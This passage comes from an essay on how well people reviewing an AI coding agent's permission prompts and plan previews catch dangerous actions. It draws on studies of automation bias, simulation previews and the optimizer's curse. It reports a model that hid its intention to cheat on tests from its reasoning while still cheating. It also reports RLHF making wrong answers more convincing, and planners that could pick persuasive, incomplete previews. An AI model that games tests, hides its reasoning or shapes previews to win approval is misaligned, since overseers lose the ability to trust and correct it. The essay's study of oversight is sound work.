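When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, this reviewer's catch rate falls from 92% to 15%, so about as many faulty drafts get through as before. Her catch rate falls because she is spending her time in the way that minimizes overall losses, not because she has become careless.

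The right amount of checking depends heavily on the stakes. If a missed error meant losing 60,000 minutes instead of 600, checking would be worthwhile until the AI's error rate fell below about 0.008%. Deleting the developer's database has stakes this high, but the prompt looks much like the one for creating a folder, so she may give it the same quick glance that was reasonable for the folder.

The reviewer also has less evidence of the agent's reliability than she might think. By the statistical method that Lijo uses, twenty harmless requests in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a danger rate as high as 14%. To show that the rate is below 0.85%, she would need to check 352 requests in a row properly and find them all harmless.

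Lijo tested how misplaced trust affected an AI reviewer that had to compare the figures in short briefs with company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, instead of none. People may not relax this much. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises research in which people relied more on automation as it became more reliable, but less than its reliability warranted.

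### Training on human approval

Training can make an AI system's bad proposals harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. Raters can reward only what they notice, so if a wrong answer looks right to them, training strengthens whatever made it look right.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave an early demonstration that training on human feedback can make a model's mistakes harder for people to spot, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading and programming questions. After the training, which was not intended to teach deception, the models convinced people more often but were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on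 the reading questions and 18 on the programming questions.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found a related problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming tasks. It sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem, and it often stated its intention to cheat in its reasoning. When they penalised reasoning that revealed this intention, the model learned to leave it out and went on cheating. The model was trained with a penalty on its reasoning rather than a person's approval of its plans, so this is only indirect evidence about approval gates. But it shows that training can remove signs of bad behaviour from a model's reasoning while the behaviour continues, so a developer who skims an agent's reasoning for signs of trouble could miss it.

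*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which weak oversight becomes part of the training of later models. They also cite research in which models told users they were right more often than other people did, and users preferred and trusted those models. Nobody in these studies was approving commands, so it is uncertain how far the problem extends to permission prompts. But if raters reward reassuring explanations, an agent will learn to write them for its bad commands as well as its good ones.

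### When the reviewer lacks the expertise

Some dangers are visible only to someone who knows the subject. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a developer who had released a feature written in Go, despite having been new to the programming language a month earlier. The developer had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit". Another developer admitted trusting the model about software libraries they had never used.

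*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a similar pattern among clinicians. People are more likely to defer to an AI's output when it is harder to check independently, and non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong outputs more often. One of the developers handled unfamiliar work by giving the same task to two agents and trusting the result more if they agreed. This helps when the agents make different mistakes, but not when they make the same one.

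Knowledge of the subject seems to help reviewers. Very experienced readers of brain scans were not swayed at all by the false aneurysms. In the mammography experiment, when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Advanced programmers also fixed more silent defects than beginners in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. All of these groups were small.

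There is less reason to expect general courses about AI to help much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o if they wished, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians received advice with serious errors in three of the cases. This group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free advice. The course did not fully protect them, but as Sánchez points out, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it, because everyone had taken it.

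A general warning may not help much at the moment of decision either. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples made up of dark and light cells. On the samples where the AI's advice was wrong, people without AI advice made errors 4% of the time. Among people with AI advice, the error rate was 35% for those who hadn't been warned and 32% for those who had. The warning had more effect in a later phase, when the warned group made errors on 15% of these samples and the unwarned group on 24%.

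Warnings about a particular case look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Half of its recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy score and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw the advice alone. But the ratings came from three other language models, so this group also had an extra automated check.

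Practice can partly offset the tendency to miss rare targets. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, when only 10% of the displays contained a T. Adding 50 trials with more frequent Ts and feedback after each answer improved detection in the ordinary trials without increasing false alarms. Many countries already require something similar at airports, where software adds images of fake weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags.

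In a second experiment, students searched for two different letters, and how much the extra trials helped them find each letter depended on how often it appeared in those trials. Planting obviously destructive commands among a developer's prompts might therefore help her notice similar commands but do little to help her notice a build command that uses a malicious component.

A reviewer can also be an expert in the tool and not know what the agent has done. Alexey Grigorev teaches Terraform, but he could not have known from that expertise that the agent had unpacked his old state file.

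## Can a preview of the outcome show what is wrong with a plan?

The prompt for `terraform destroy` showed the developer the command but not its effect. A preview could address this by showing her the effect while she could still refuse. People worried about superhuman AI debated previews years before anyone sold coding agents. They used thought experiments, so they didn't measure how often reviewers catch dangerous plans, but they explained how a preview can mislead even a reviewer who reads all of it.

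### A planner that stops at the plan

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which was trying to work out how to make a superhuman AI safe. In one part, which a reader of the forum LessWrong reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he complained that the group had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Both begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action. A tool summarises the calculation for the user, who decides what to do next. The summary includes the recommended action, its probable intermediate results and other actions that scored well.

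Karnofsky's model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the driver. He had worked out the details a year earlier in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, which appears in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). There he sketched the program in a few lines of code:

a. Work out from the user's request what would count as success.

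b. For each possible action, predict the outcome and score it.

c. Keep the action with the highest score.

d. Report that action to the user, broken into its parts, with predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction in step b would require more than people and computers could already do. He treated the report as a solved problem, and most of the later argument is about whether he was right.

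Karnofsky expected mistakes, since a tool might misread the question and rank the wrong action first. But he saw no reason to expect the program to deceive its user, because it would have no aim that deception could serve. He also didn't think a preview would stop harmful use, and he told Tallinn that such a system would be dangerous if its user were greedy or malicious.

Plan mode in Claude Code works like Karnofsky's tool until the user approves the plan, and then the same program carries it out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described something similar in *Superintelligence* (2014). He suggested that a "genie", his word for an AI that carries out a command and then waits for the next one, could first describe the likely outcome and ask the user to confirm. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to that part of the book, notes that an AI with a standing mandate to act on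 its own could offer the same preview. Bostrom saw the appeal of looking at an outcome before making it irrevocable, but he warned that deciding whether and how to use a preview is harder than it seems.

### Choosing what to show

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He pointed out that the true reasons for a recommendation may be unreadable. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cure for cancer, people may have no way to check for themselves that the protein it encodes will fold as predicted.

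The system has to pick one short account from a great many possible ones. Like picking the best plan, this is an optimisation, and it needs a measure of what "best" means. The instruction "Show the user what will happen" sounds harmless because it leaves that measure out. Yudkowsky explained that following it might involve modelling the user and the world, predicting how closely the user's beliefs would match the world after each possible explanation, and choosing an explanation on that basis, which means the system would select its words for their effect on a person.

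Yudkowsky then considered some measures that such a system might aim at. If it aims at accurate beliefs, it may find a prediction that comes true because the user believes it. In an example he adapted from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. If the system aims at a good final result, it may tell the user something false that leads him to bring that result about. If it aims at the user's happiness, it may talk him into taking drugs. Yudkowsky thought every proposal of this kind would turn out to have some such gap once its author wrote it down precisely, though he did not claim that any one of these failures was certain.

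A similar problem arises if the measure is the user's approval. Suppose a system gives a plan 10 points if it goes ahead and none if it doesn't. The user would approve the plan 20% of the time after reading a full description, which mentions an awkward side effect, and 90% of the time after reading a shorter description that is also true but omits the side effect. If the system scores each description by what will happen after the user reads it, the full one is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 points and the short one 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the system shows the short one, although nobody programmed it to deceive.

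Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents* (2012), argued that the summary is nearly the whole problem. A plan that ends in catastrophe will be a long series of steps, such as funding a laboratory, emailing a politician or typing some commands. The catastrophe won't be labelled, so the user will depend on the system to explain what the steps would do together. If the designers define a good summary as one that people in the future would agree was good, a plan that alters people's minds until they agree will score well. Asking for several summaries and choosing the best won't solve this, because the designers don't know what any of the summarised plans would really do. Armstrong accepted that they could practise on toy problems and make spot checks, but he didn't think this would give much security.

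### Does the planner need to predict the user's reaction?

Karnofsky answered that his tool scores a plan by what would happen if somebody carried it out, and describes the plan only afterwards. In the example with the two descriptions, the plan is worth 10 points whichever one the user reads, so the score gives the system no reason to prefer the shorter one.

In the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky proposed a way to keep the two steps apart. One fixed routine would print the plan in readable form, and another would answer questions such as "What will be its effect on ___?" Neither would try to maximise anything. People would examine the plan, adjust the goal if the plan looked destructive, and run the program again. They would automate more of the process only after seeing it produce safe plans repeatedly.

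If the separation holds, it removes the pressure towards persuasive descriptions, a large part of Yudkowsky's worry. Yudkowsky accepted that somebody might build such a system but expected it to be hard, because explaining something in ordinary language may require reasoning about what the listener will understand. Experiments by Wen, Zhong and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings can also undo the separation, even if the designers never wrote approval into a formula.

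Predicting the user's reaction might have an advantage too. A commenter on Armstrong's essay pointed out that a system that needs human approval gains nothing by proposing to kill everyone, because people would refuse. Armstrong had already argued that people carrying out a plan that begins "kill Abdul, then kill Beatrice" will soon grow suspicious and stop, so such a plan won't achieve much. But he concluded that a system that takes such refusals into account will favour plans that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. Whether his conclusion applies to a particular system depends on whether its score includes what people do after reading the plan.

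The other disagreement was about readability. Karnofsky pointed out that nobody could make sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations, yet anyone can read the map. He argued that programmers had solved this kind of problem many times by building good displays and improving them through use. Yudkowsky countered with the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he doubted that anyone could say why it recommended a particular film. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good displays for that purpose, but neither of them had checked. Yudkowsky did plan to keep parts of his own AI understandable to its programmers, and guessed that doing so might account for 30% of the total difficulty.

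Another commenter on the reply argued that the designers of a route planner know in advance that drivers care about turns, distance and time, so they can build a display that shows them. A system that makes plans in any field has to work out for itself what to display. On this view, Karnofsky's examples are good evidence about software with a narrow job but weak evidence about a general planner. Terraform has a narrow job, and a plain list of what it is about to delete would give the developer most of the information she needs.

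### An honest summary that leaves out the fatal detail

Even a system with no incentive to mislead has to leave some effects out of a preview. Yudkowsky imagined two plans for rescuing his grandmother from a burning house, one of which destroys her music collection. A system that has not learned that people value music might not mention this difference. It might also offer to free up a large amount of computer storage without listing "overwrites everyone's music collection" among the effects. Making it report every changed file would not help, because the report would include its own internal files and be too long for the user to finish.

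The same thing could happen on a small scale at the developer's school. Suppose she asks an agent to cut the storage bill without disturbing any current course. The agent plans to delete 40,000 files that nobody has opened for two years. It predicts the result correctly and shows her this preview:

- The monthly bill falls from $600 to $200.
- Every current course works exactly as before.
- 40,000 old files disappear for good, mostly video drafts and duplicate images.

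Every line is true, but 300 of the files are the school's only copies of former students' certificates. Nobody has opened them in the past two years because no employer has asked for proof. If the developer saw them on the list, she would reject the plan at once.

The agent could show her all 40,000 file names, but reading them at one second each would take her more than 11 hours. It could list the largest items first, but if the certificates average 100 kilobytes and the plan deletes 600 gigabytes, they make up only 0.005% of the total. It could group the files by type, but the certificates would be hard to spot among thousands of old handouts in the same format. These are all sensible ways to summarise a deletion, but the agent would need a rule such as "mention whatever she would mind losing" to bring up the certificates reliably, and an agent that could apply that rule reliably would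 already have kept them.

Grace makes this argument in general terms. The future is large and complicated compared with a human brain, or with a short conversation between a person and an AI, so a preview must leave out nearly all of it. If the AI understands the user's values fairly well, its remaining mistakes will be subtle, and the user will notice them only if the AI draws attention to them. It can do that only if it has some idea that they might matter.

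For Grace, then, a preview helps when the AI knows that a plan has some feature but is unsure whether the user would object. An agent that suspected the school might need its certificates could ask about them in one line, and the developer could answer in one word. An agent that was sure she needed them would leave them out of the plan without asking, and one that had no such suspicion would not know to ask.

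Karnofsky's question-answering routine partly solves this problem, but it is most useful to someone who already suspects where the damage will be. The developer could use a good predictor to find out what former students would lose. But she would have to think of asking about them, and both her request and the preview were about current students.

Grace's argument applies to an AI that mostly understands its user, even if the AI is neither deceptive nor superhuman. A cruder system makes more obvious mistakes, which a short preview will often reveal. As agents improve, each preview may reveal less, because the remaining mistakes will be the ones a summary is likely to leave out.

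### Which errors come to light

Previews are most useful when the system has misread a request. Although Armstrong was sceptical about tool AI, he thought that a list of terrible plans would be valuable. If people ask for an end to suffering and the list opens with ways to kill everyone, they know that the system has misunderstood them. They can correct it and try again, and after a few rounds a good plan may appear near the top. Karnofsky gave the everyday example of a driver who sees the route heading for the wrong place and types in a different destination. The agent that took "clean up old branches" to include the shared server could have been corrected in the same way if a preview had named the server. Alexey Grigorev did realise something was wrong when he saw a surprising number of new resources, but by then it was too late to object.

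A preview can reveal that the system misread a request only if it describes the result without simply repeating the request. A commenter on the repost of Karnofsky's objection joked about someone asking a tool for peace on earth. The tool displays "press Enter for achieving peace", and two years later the only sound is crickets. The user learned from the preview only that the system had received the request.

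A preview is much less useful when the system and its user share the same mistake. If the agent believes that Terraform's list contains only duplicates, its preview will show the duplicates disappearing and the site still running. The developer believes the same thing, so the preview reinforces her mistake. Running many simulations would not help if they all started from that belief. A list that ordinary software reads straight from the state file would be better, because it would include the live database whatever the agent believed.

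Even an independent list like that would not save the certificates. It would include their names among 40,000 others, and nothing would lead the agent or the software that made the list to put them at the top.

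## Does watching many versions of the outcome help?

A preview usually shows one predicted result, but the same plan can turn out in several ways. A file may fail to copy, or a student may hand in homework while the site is moving. One remedy is to simulate the plan many times and let the reviewer look through the results. Here, "variant" means either one of these simulated outcomes or one of several alternative plans for the same goal.

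In *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard described a system for showing people who design AI agents what a proposed set of goals would lead to. First, a program observes the world and learns a model of it. The designers then place the proposed agent in a simulation built from that model, where it acts until a fixed end date. Chance affects each run, so the system repeats the simulation to collect a sample of possible futures. The designers explore these in a display like Google Earth, moving around the map and through time. A grid shows several futures side by side, and choosing a new place or date in one changes all the others to match. The software also calculates statistics, for example about people's health and wealth.

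Hibbard's simulations would show the future that the agent predicts its actions will cause. He did not expect these predictions to be accurate, but they are enough to expose a bad goal, because an agent that means to do something terrible will predict it. They are much less useful against harm that the agent doesn't foresee.

He also considered whether the agent might work out that people would watch the simulation, and offer to work for them in the real world if they tampered with the simulation in its favour. He therefore wanted every simulation to finish before anyone looked at it, and gave the agent no goals beyond the end date. He thought the greatest risk came from the users, who might be tempted to make the system act in the real world on their behalf.

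Eli, a LessWrong user, sketched a more ambitious planner. When a user asks for something like a cure for cancer, it generates hundreds or even millions of plans, each with a simulation of its outcome. A model of human preferences ranks the plans. The user then explores the highest-ranked ones at any timescale, with simple explanations and warnings about consequences the model predicts the user will dislike.

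Eli pointed out that if the model of human preferences lacks something important, it may rank an abhorrent plan highly and give no warning about the abhorrent part. Eli thought that having teams of users explore the simulations at great length would help "somewhat", and also suggested preferring plans that people can reverse.

Hibbard's users watch many outcomes of one design, whereas Eli's users watch a few plans that a machine has picked from a great many, and this selection creates a separate problem.

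### How many outcomes would she have to watch?

Suppose the developer's agent simulates her move to the new cloud service, and the database is lost in 1% of the simulated outcomes. If harm appears in a share p of outcomes, and she watches k of them chosen at random, the chance that at least one contains the harm is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1%, that is 9.6% for 10 viewings and 63% for 100.

She must also notice the harm when it appears. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. If she has the same chance of noticing the harm each time it appears, p in the formula falls from 1% to 0.136%, so the result depends strongly on her attention. Her chance might be higher, because a simulation of an empty database might be much easier to recognise as harmful than a command.

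| Outcomes watched | Chance that the harm appears at least once | Chance that she notices it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 63% | 13% |
| 300 | 95% | 34% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 74% |

At one minute each, 1,000 outcomes would take her almost 17 hours.

The last column assumes that every appearance of the harm gives her a fresh chance to notice it. If she misses it because she doesn't know what an empty table in the database means, she will probably miss it again. In the extreme case, 13.6% of reviewers always recognise the harm and the rest never do. The harm has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 viewings, so the chance that a reviewer catches it is 13.6% of 63%, or about 9%. More viewings can't raise that chance above 13.6%.

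Whether viewings are independent matters even more when the harm is certain. Suppose every variant shows the database disappearing. If each viewing gives a reviewer an independent 13.6% chance of noticing, ten viewings raise her chance to 77%. But if the same reviewers miss it every time, the share who notice stays at 13.6%.

A run of harmless outcomes, like a run of harmless requests, is weak evidence of safety. Even if a reviewer watches 100 harmless outcomes with perfect attention, the true rate of harmful ones could still be almost 3%.

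All these figures assume that the simulator can produce the harm. If it leaves the harm out of every version, as it will when the agent shares the developer's mistake about the state file, p and the result are both zero for any k. If there is a 50% chance that the simulator has this blind spot, her chance of catching the harm is at most 50%.

If someone can name a harm in advance, people don't need to watch for it. Software can search a million simulated outcomes for a missing database and count the cases, much as Hibbard's system calculates statistics about health and wealth. Human viewers are most useful for harms that nobody thought to list, such as the loss of former students' certificates, but these are also the harms they are least prepared to notice.

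### Learning from random outcomes

People can learn a lot from watching random outcomes when they know what to look for. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, asked 288 people about the amounts of different chemicals in vials of seawater. One group saw error bars, which mark the average and the range that covers 95% of the vials. Another saw violin plots, shapes that are wider where a value is more common. A third saw an animation that showed a new randomly drawn vial every 0.4 seconds.

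The main question was how many vials out of 100 would contain more of chemical B than of chemical A. People who watched the animation were wrong by 9 to 13 percentage points on average, depending on the data. With the still charts, the average error was 35 to 63 points. When the comparison included a third chemical, the error was 14 points with the animation and about 36 with the still charts.

Viewers of the animation can count the frames in which B is higher, but to work out how often that happens from two error bars, they need some knowledge of probability. The animation also shows which things happen together. In one data set, A and B rose and fell together, which neither still chart could show. Simulated variants could give the developer the same kind of information about her plan, such as whether the backup tends to fail in the same runs as the move itself.

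For questions about a single chemical, the animation was usually no better than the still charts. It was worse for estimating the average when the amounts varied widely.

Participants watched a median of 89 frames per question, and those who watched more were not measurably more accurate. This doesn't show that extra frames are useless, because participants chose how long to watch. But each extra frame should help less than the one before, since halving the error takes four times as many frames. Hullman and colleagues calculate that if the true figure is 66%, someone who counts perfectly will usually get within 19 percentage points of it after 25 frames and within 9 after 100.

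Later experiments found similar results. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) extended the work to trends. *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* reports that people overestimated a treatment's effect when they saw the likely range of the average result instead of the range of individual results. Animated outcomes reduced that error more than changing the chart's scale did.

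Participants in these experiments were told what to judge, but a reviewer at an approval gate is not, and may focus on something irrelevant. *Designing and Evaluating Sampling Strategies for Multiple-Forecast Visualization (MFV)* (2024) cites early evidence that charts with several forecasts help people predict trends. But Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues found in *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* (2026) that viewers relied partly on incidental features of the charts, such as where lines crossed or ended.

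### When several AI answers disagree

A reviewer might also compare several answers from an AI. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages had the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others had Germany. The participants then answered three questions about what they had read, without looking anything up.

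People who saw conflicting passages thought less of the AI's abilities. Raw comprehension scores were about the same with and without a conflict, but conflict was associated with better comprehension after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct. One participant said that having two different answers "made me think more about what the text was saying".

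This benefit appeared with two passages but not with three. With three, many people chose the answer that most of the passages gave. One participant explained that they felt confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages". Lee and colleagues suspect that the extra reading also led people to skim.

Agreement among the passages strongly affected people's answers. Of the 19 people who began with the right answer and then saw only wrong passages, 18 switched to the wrong answer. When two of the three passages were wrong, 11 of 16 switched. These groups are small, and because the question was about the content of the passages, some people may have been reporting what they had read rather than what they believed.

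Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied this more closely with 348 people and panels of one, three or five AIs. Participants made 50 predictions, such as whether a person described in census data earned more than $50,000. For each one, they answered, read the AIs' advice and answered again. Each AI was right 70% of the time, and participants were right 64% of the time before seeing any advice.

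On the income task, people scored 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. Three AIs also helped people more than one did in predicting whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again, but not in predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. Five AIs were not reliably better than one on any of the three tasks.

The danger lies in panels that are unanimous and wrong. These are the figures for the income task with three AIs, in cases where the participant's first answer differed from that of the majority:

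| | All three AIs agreed | The AIs split two to one |
|---|---|---|
| Majority wrong: participant kept a correct answer | 21% | 60% |
| Majority right: participant switched to the correct answer | 90% | 46% |

Unanimity made people more likely to follow the AIs' advice, whether it was good or bad. Following unanimous advice was reasonable in this experiment, because the AIs were usually right when they all agreed. When a single AI disagreed with the rest, people avoided some wrong answers but also missed some right ones. When five AIs split three to two, people did no better after reading the advice than before, and they became less confident. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and information overload.

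The AIs in the panel were simple statistical models, selected to differ in individual cases. Ten variants produced by one agent will usually be much more alike. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that sampling a model repeatedly can confidently reproduce a shared error, so agreement between models is poor evidence of truth. If the developer's agent shows her ten previews based on the same mistaken belief about the state file, the previews will be unanimous. Judging by the experiments, that may make her more willing to approve than a single preview would.

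### Choosing the best of a hundred plans

An agent can also generate many different plans, score each one and show the reviewer only the winner. This tends to find better plans, but it makes the winner look better than it is.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Every appraisal contains some error, so a plan can rank first because it is good or because its appraisal was too generous, and usually both contribute. *Optimizer's curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes their simplest example. Three options are all worth zero, and their appraisals have random errors with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of one. The appraisals are right on average for each option, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

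Now suppose the agent compares 100 plans for moving the developer's website. Their true worth averages 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. The appraisals also have random errors with a standard deviation of 10, unrelated to the plans' true worth. If both follow a bell curve:

a. The spreads combine to give the scores a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1.

b. The highest of 100 scores is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. That gives the winner a lead of 2.51 × 14.1, or about 35.5 points, and a score of 85.5.

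c. True worth and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the lead. The winner is really worth about 67.7 points.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general rule that error makes up the same share of the winning plan's lead as of the variance in scores, which is one half here. When the agent compares more plans, that share stays the same, but the number of points due to error grows.

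| Plans compared | Winner's apparent lead over the average plan | Winner's real lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 21.8 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 35.5 | 17.7 |
| 1,000 | 45.8 | 22.9 |

The winner of 100 is still a much better choice than a plan picked at random. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that someone who only wants to choose the best option needs to know which one it is, and it doesn't matter if the estimate of its value is too high. But a reviewer at an approval gate also has to decide whether the plan is good enough to carry out. If the developer would refuse anything worth less than 75 points, she would approve the winner based on its average score of 85.5, even though its true worth averages 67.7.

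A milder version of this happens even with a single plan. Suppose a plan would do 10 points of harm, its appraisal has a typical error of 10 points, and the reviewer approves it only if the appraisal is positive. She will approve it about 16% of the time. In those cases, by a formula in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, the appraisal is too high by about 15 points on average, even though the errors cancel out over all appraisals.

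Smith and Winkler propose a correction they call "disciplined skepticism". The reviewer starts from what such plans are usually worth and moves only part of the way towards the appraisal. In the example with 100 plans, she would halve the winner's lead over the usual value and treat its score of 85.5 as about 68. To do this she has to know how large the errors usually are, which is hard to learn about an agent that makes a new kind of plan each time.

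Simulated variants can help here if the agent uses them before it ranks the plans, and the reviewer doesn't have to watch any of them. Suppose the agent runs one simulation of each plan, and its errors come entirely from chance. If it instead runs 25 of each and averages them, the typical error falls from 10 points to 2, and the amount by which it overrates the winning plan falls from about 18 points to 1.

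Averaging won't remove an error that every simulation shares, and choosing among many plans can favor those that the error makes look better than they are. For example, an agent might compare 100 versions of the plan to cut the school's storage bill. Only one deletes the former students' certificates, and it saves the most money because it deletes the most data. The appraisal includes the money saved but not the loss of the certificates. An agent that picked a version at random would put the certificates in danger 1% of the time, while an agent that picks the version with the largest savings will do so every time.

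This is the failure Eli feared when asking how to stop a planner from finding blind spots in its model of human preferences. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves that a related failure is possible even when the appraisal model is accurate on average and checked on separate data. The model can still be badly wrong about unusual options, because it has little data on them, and one of those options may rank first. In the paper's deliberately simple example, none of the benefit the model predicts for the top-ranked option is real.

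The developer would not learn much from seeing the top five plans instead of the top one, since all five scored highest on the same appraisal. She might learn more by comparing the top plan with an ordinary one and asking where the extra saving comes from.

### Showing where the variants differ

Variety helps most when it reveals a disagreement that the reviewer can investigate. Two simulations of `terraform destroy` would be enough for the developer if one started from what the agent believes the command will delete and the other from the state file. Only the duplicates disappear in the first simulation, while the second also deletes the live database. She can see from this difference that something is wrong and where to look, without fully understanding either simulation.

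Contradictions within a single answer can also help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people. Explanations generally made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers, but participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were inconsistent.

 

The studies of passages and panels both favour small numbers. Lee and colleagues recommend showing two outputs, with the differences highlighted, when a model is often wrong, and one output when it is right more than 90% of the time. That threshold suits questions about Nobel prizes but is much too low for a command that could destroy a database, where even 99% may not be enough. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest drawing attention to the minority view so that people don't overlook it among the answers that agree. An agent could run hundreds of simulations and show the reviewer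 one typical result and the one that differs most from it.

Even a useful warning can take the place of checking, and a developer who sees two simulations disagree is safer only if she then opens the state file. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing people how unsure an AI was. Marking uncertainty in individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Marking uncertainty in the relations within an answer made people less confident in their own answers, but they also did fewer internet searches and opened fewer of the links provided.

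## What does repeated reviewing do to attention and judgement?

A person who answers an agent's requests all day may end up clicking yes without reading. This is approval fatigue, and the name suggests tiredness, which a break should cure. Tiredness is only part of it. Suppose the developer with the school website has worked with her agent for a month and answers forty prompts on an ordinary day. At least four things could be happening to her:

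a. Her attention drifts the longer she keeps watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement.

b. The prompts look alike, and she responds less to each one. This is habituation.

c. The agent has been right so often that checking hardly seems worth the trouble. This is learned trust.

d. She has read some of the agent's statements so many times that they feel true. This is an effect of familiarity.

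All four can end in the same quick click, so they look the same in a record of approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. In a screening survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and three said they read prompts carefully. A product that responds to those clicks by asking less often is relying on approvals from people who mostly didn't read the prompts carefully.

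### Keeping watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. He built an equally monotonous test, in which observers watched a clock-like hand move in regular steps against a white background and had to report its rare double jumps. In the results he published in 1948, their detection rate over a two-hour watch fell steeply in the first half hour and then more slowly. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies have mostly found the same pattern in group averages, though individuals seldom follow it closely.

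Psychologists still disagree about why attention falls. According to *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, the predominant explanation is depletion, the idea that watching is hard mental work that drains attention faster than people can restore it. In several studies, attention did fall faster when the task was harder, and lack of sleep made the decline worse.

The main rival explanation is boredom. People sometimes do worse on an easy monitoring task than on a demanding one, and better when the task is more varied. One study found a marked decline in performance under light and heavy mental loads but none under a moderate load, though researchers haven't always replicated that result.

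In other accounts, no mental resource runs out. One is that the mind wanders by default, and people gradually lose the control they need to keep it on the task. Another is that people continually and unconsciously weigh the benefit of staying on the task against other uses of their attention. How to help a reviewer depends on which account is right, because a depleted reviewer needs fewer or simpler prompts, while a bored one may need more demanding ones.

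A lower catch rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is worse at telling dangerous prompts from safe ones. Suppose she stops a prompt when it seems dangerous enough to her, and dangerous prompts seem more dangerous than safe ones by 1.5 standard deviations on average. Under signal detection theory, the standard model of such judgements, if she stops 3% of safe prompts, she will stop 35% of dangerous ones.

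Now suppose her catch rate falls to 20%. There are two ways this could happen:

| | Gap between dangerous and safe prompts | Safe prompts stopped | Dangerous prompts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.5 | 3% | 35% |
| Later, if she sees the difference less clearly | About 1.05 | 3% | 20% |
| Later, if she wants stronger evidence before objecting | 1.5 | 1% | 20% |

Hemmerich and colleagues cite an argument that much of the vigilance decrement is a growing reluctance to respond, as in the last row, rather than a declining ability to detect signals. They note that few studies report the figures needed to check this. We can't tell which caused the fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers, because Anthropic didn't publish their false alarms.

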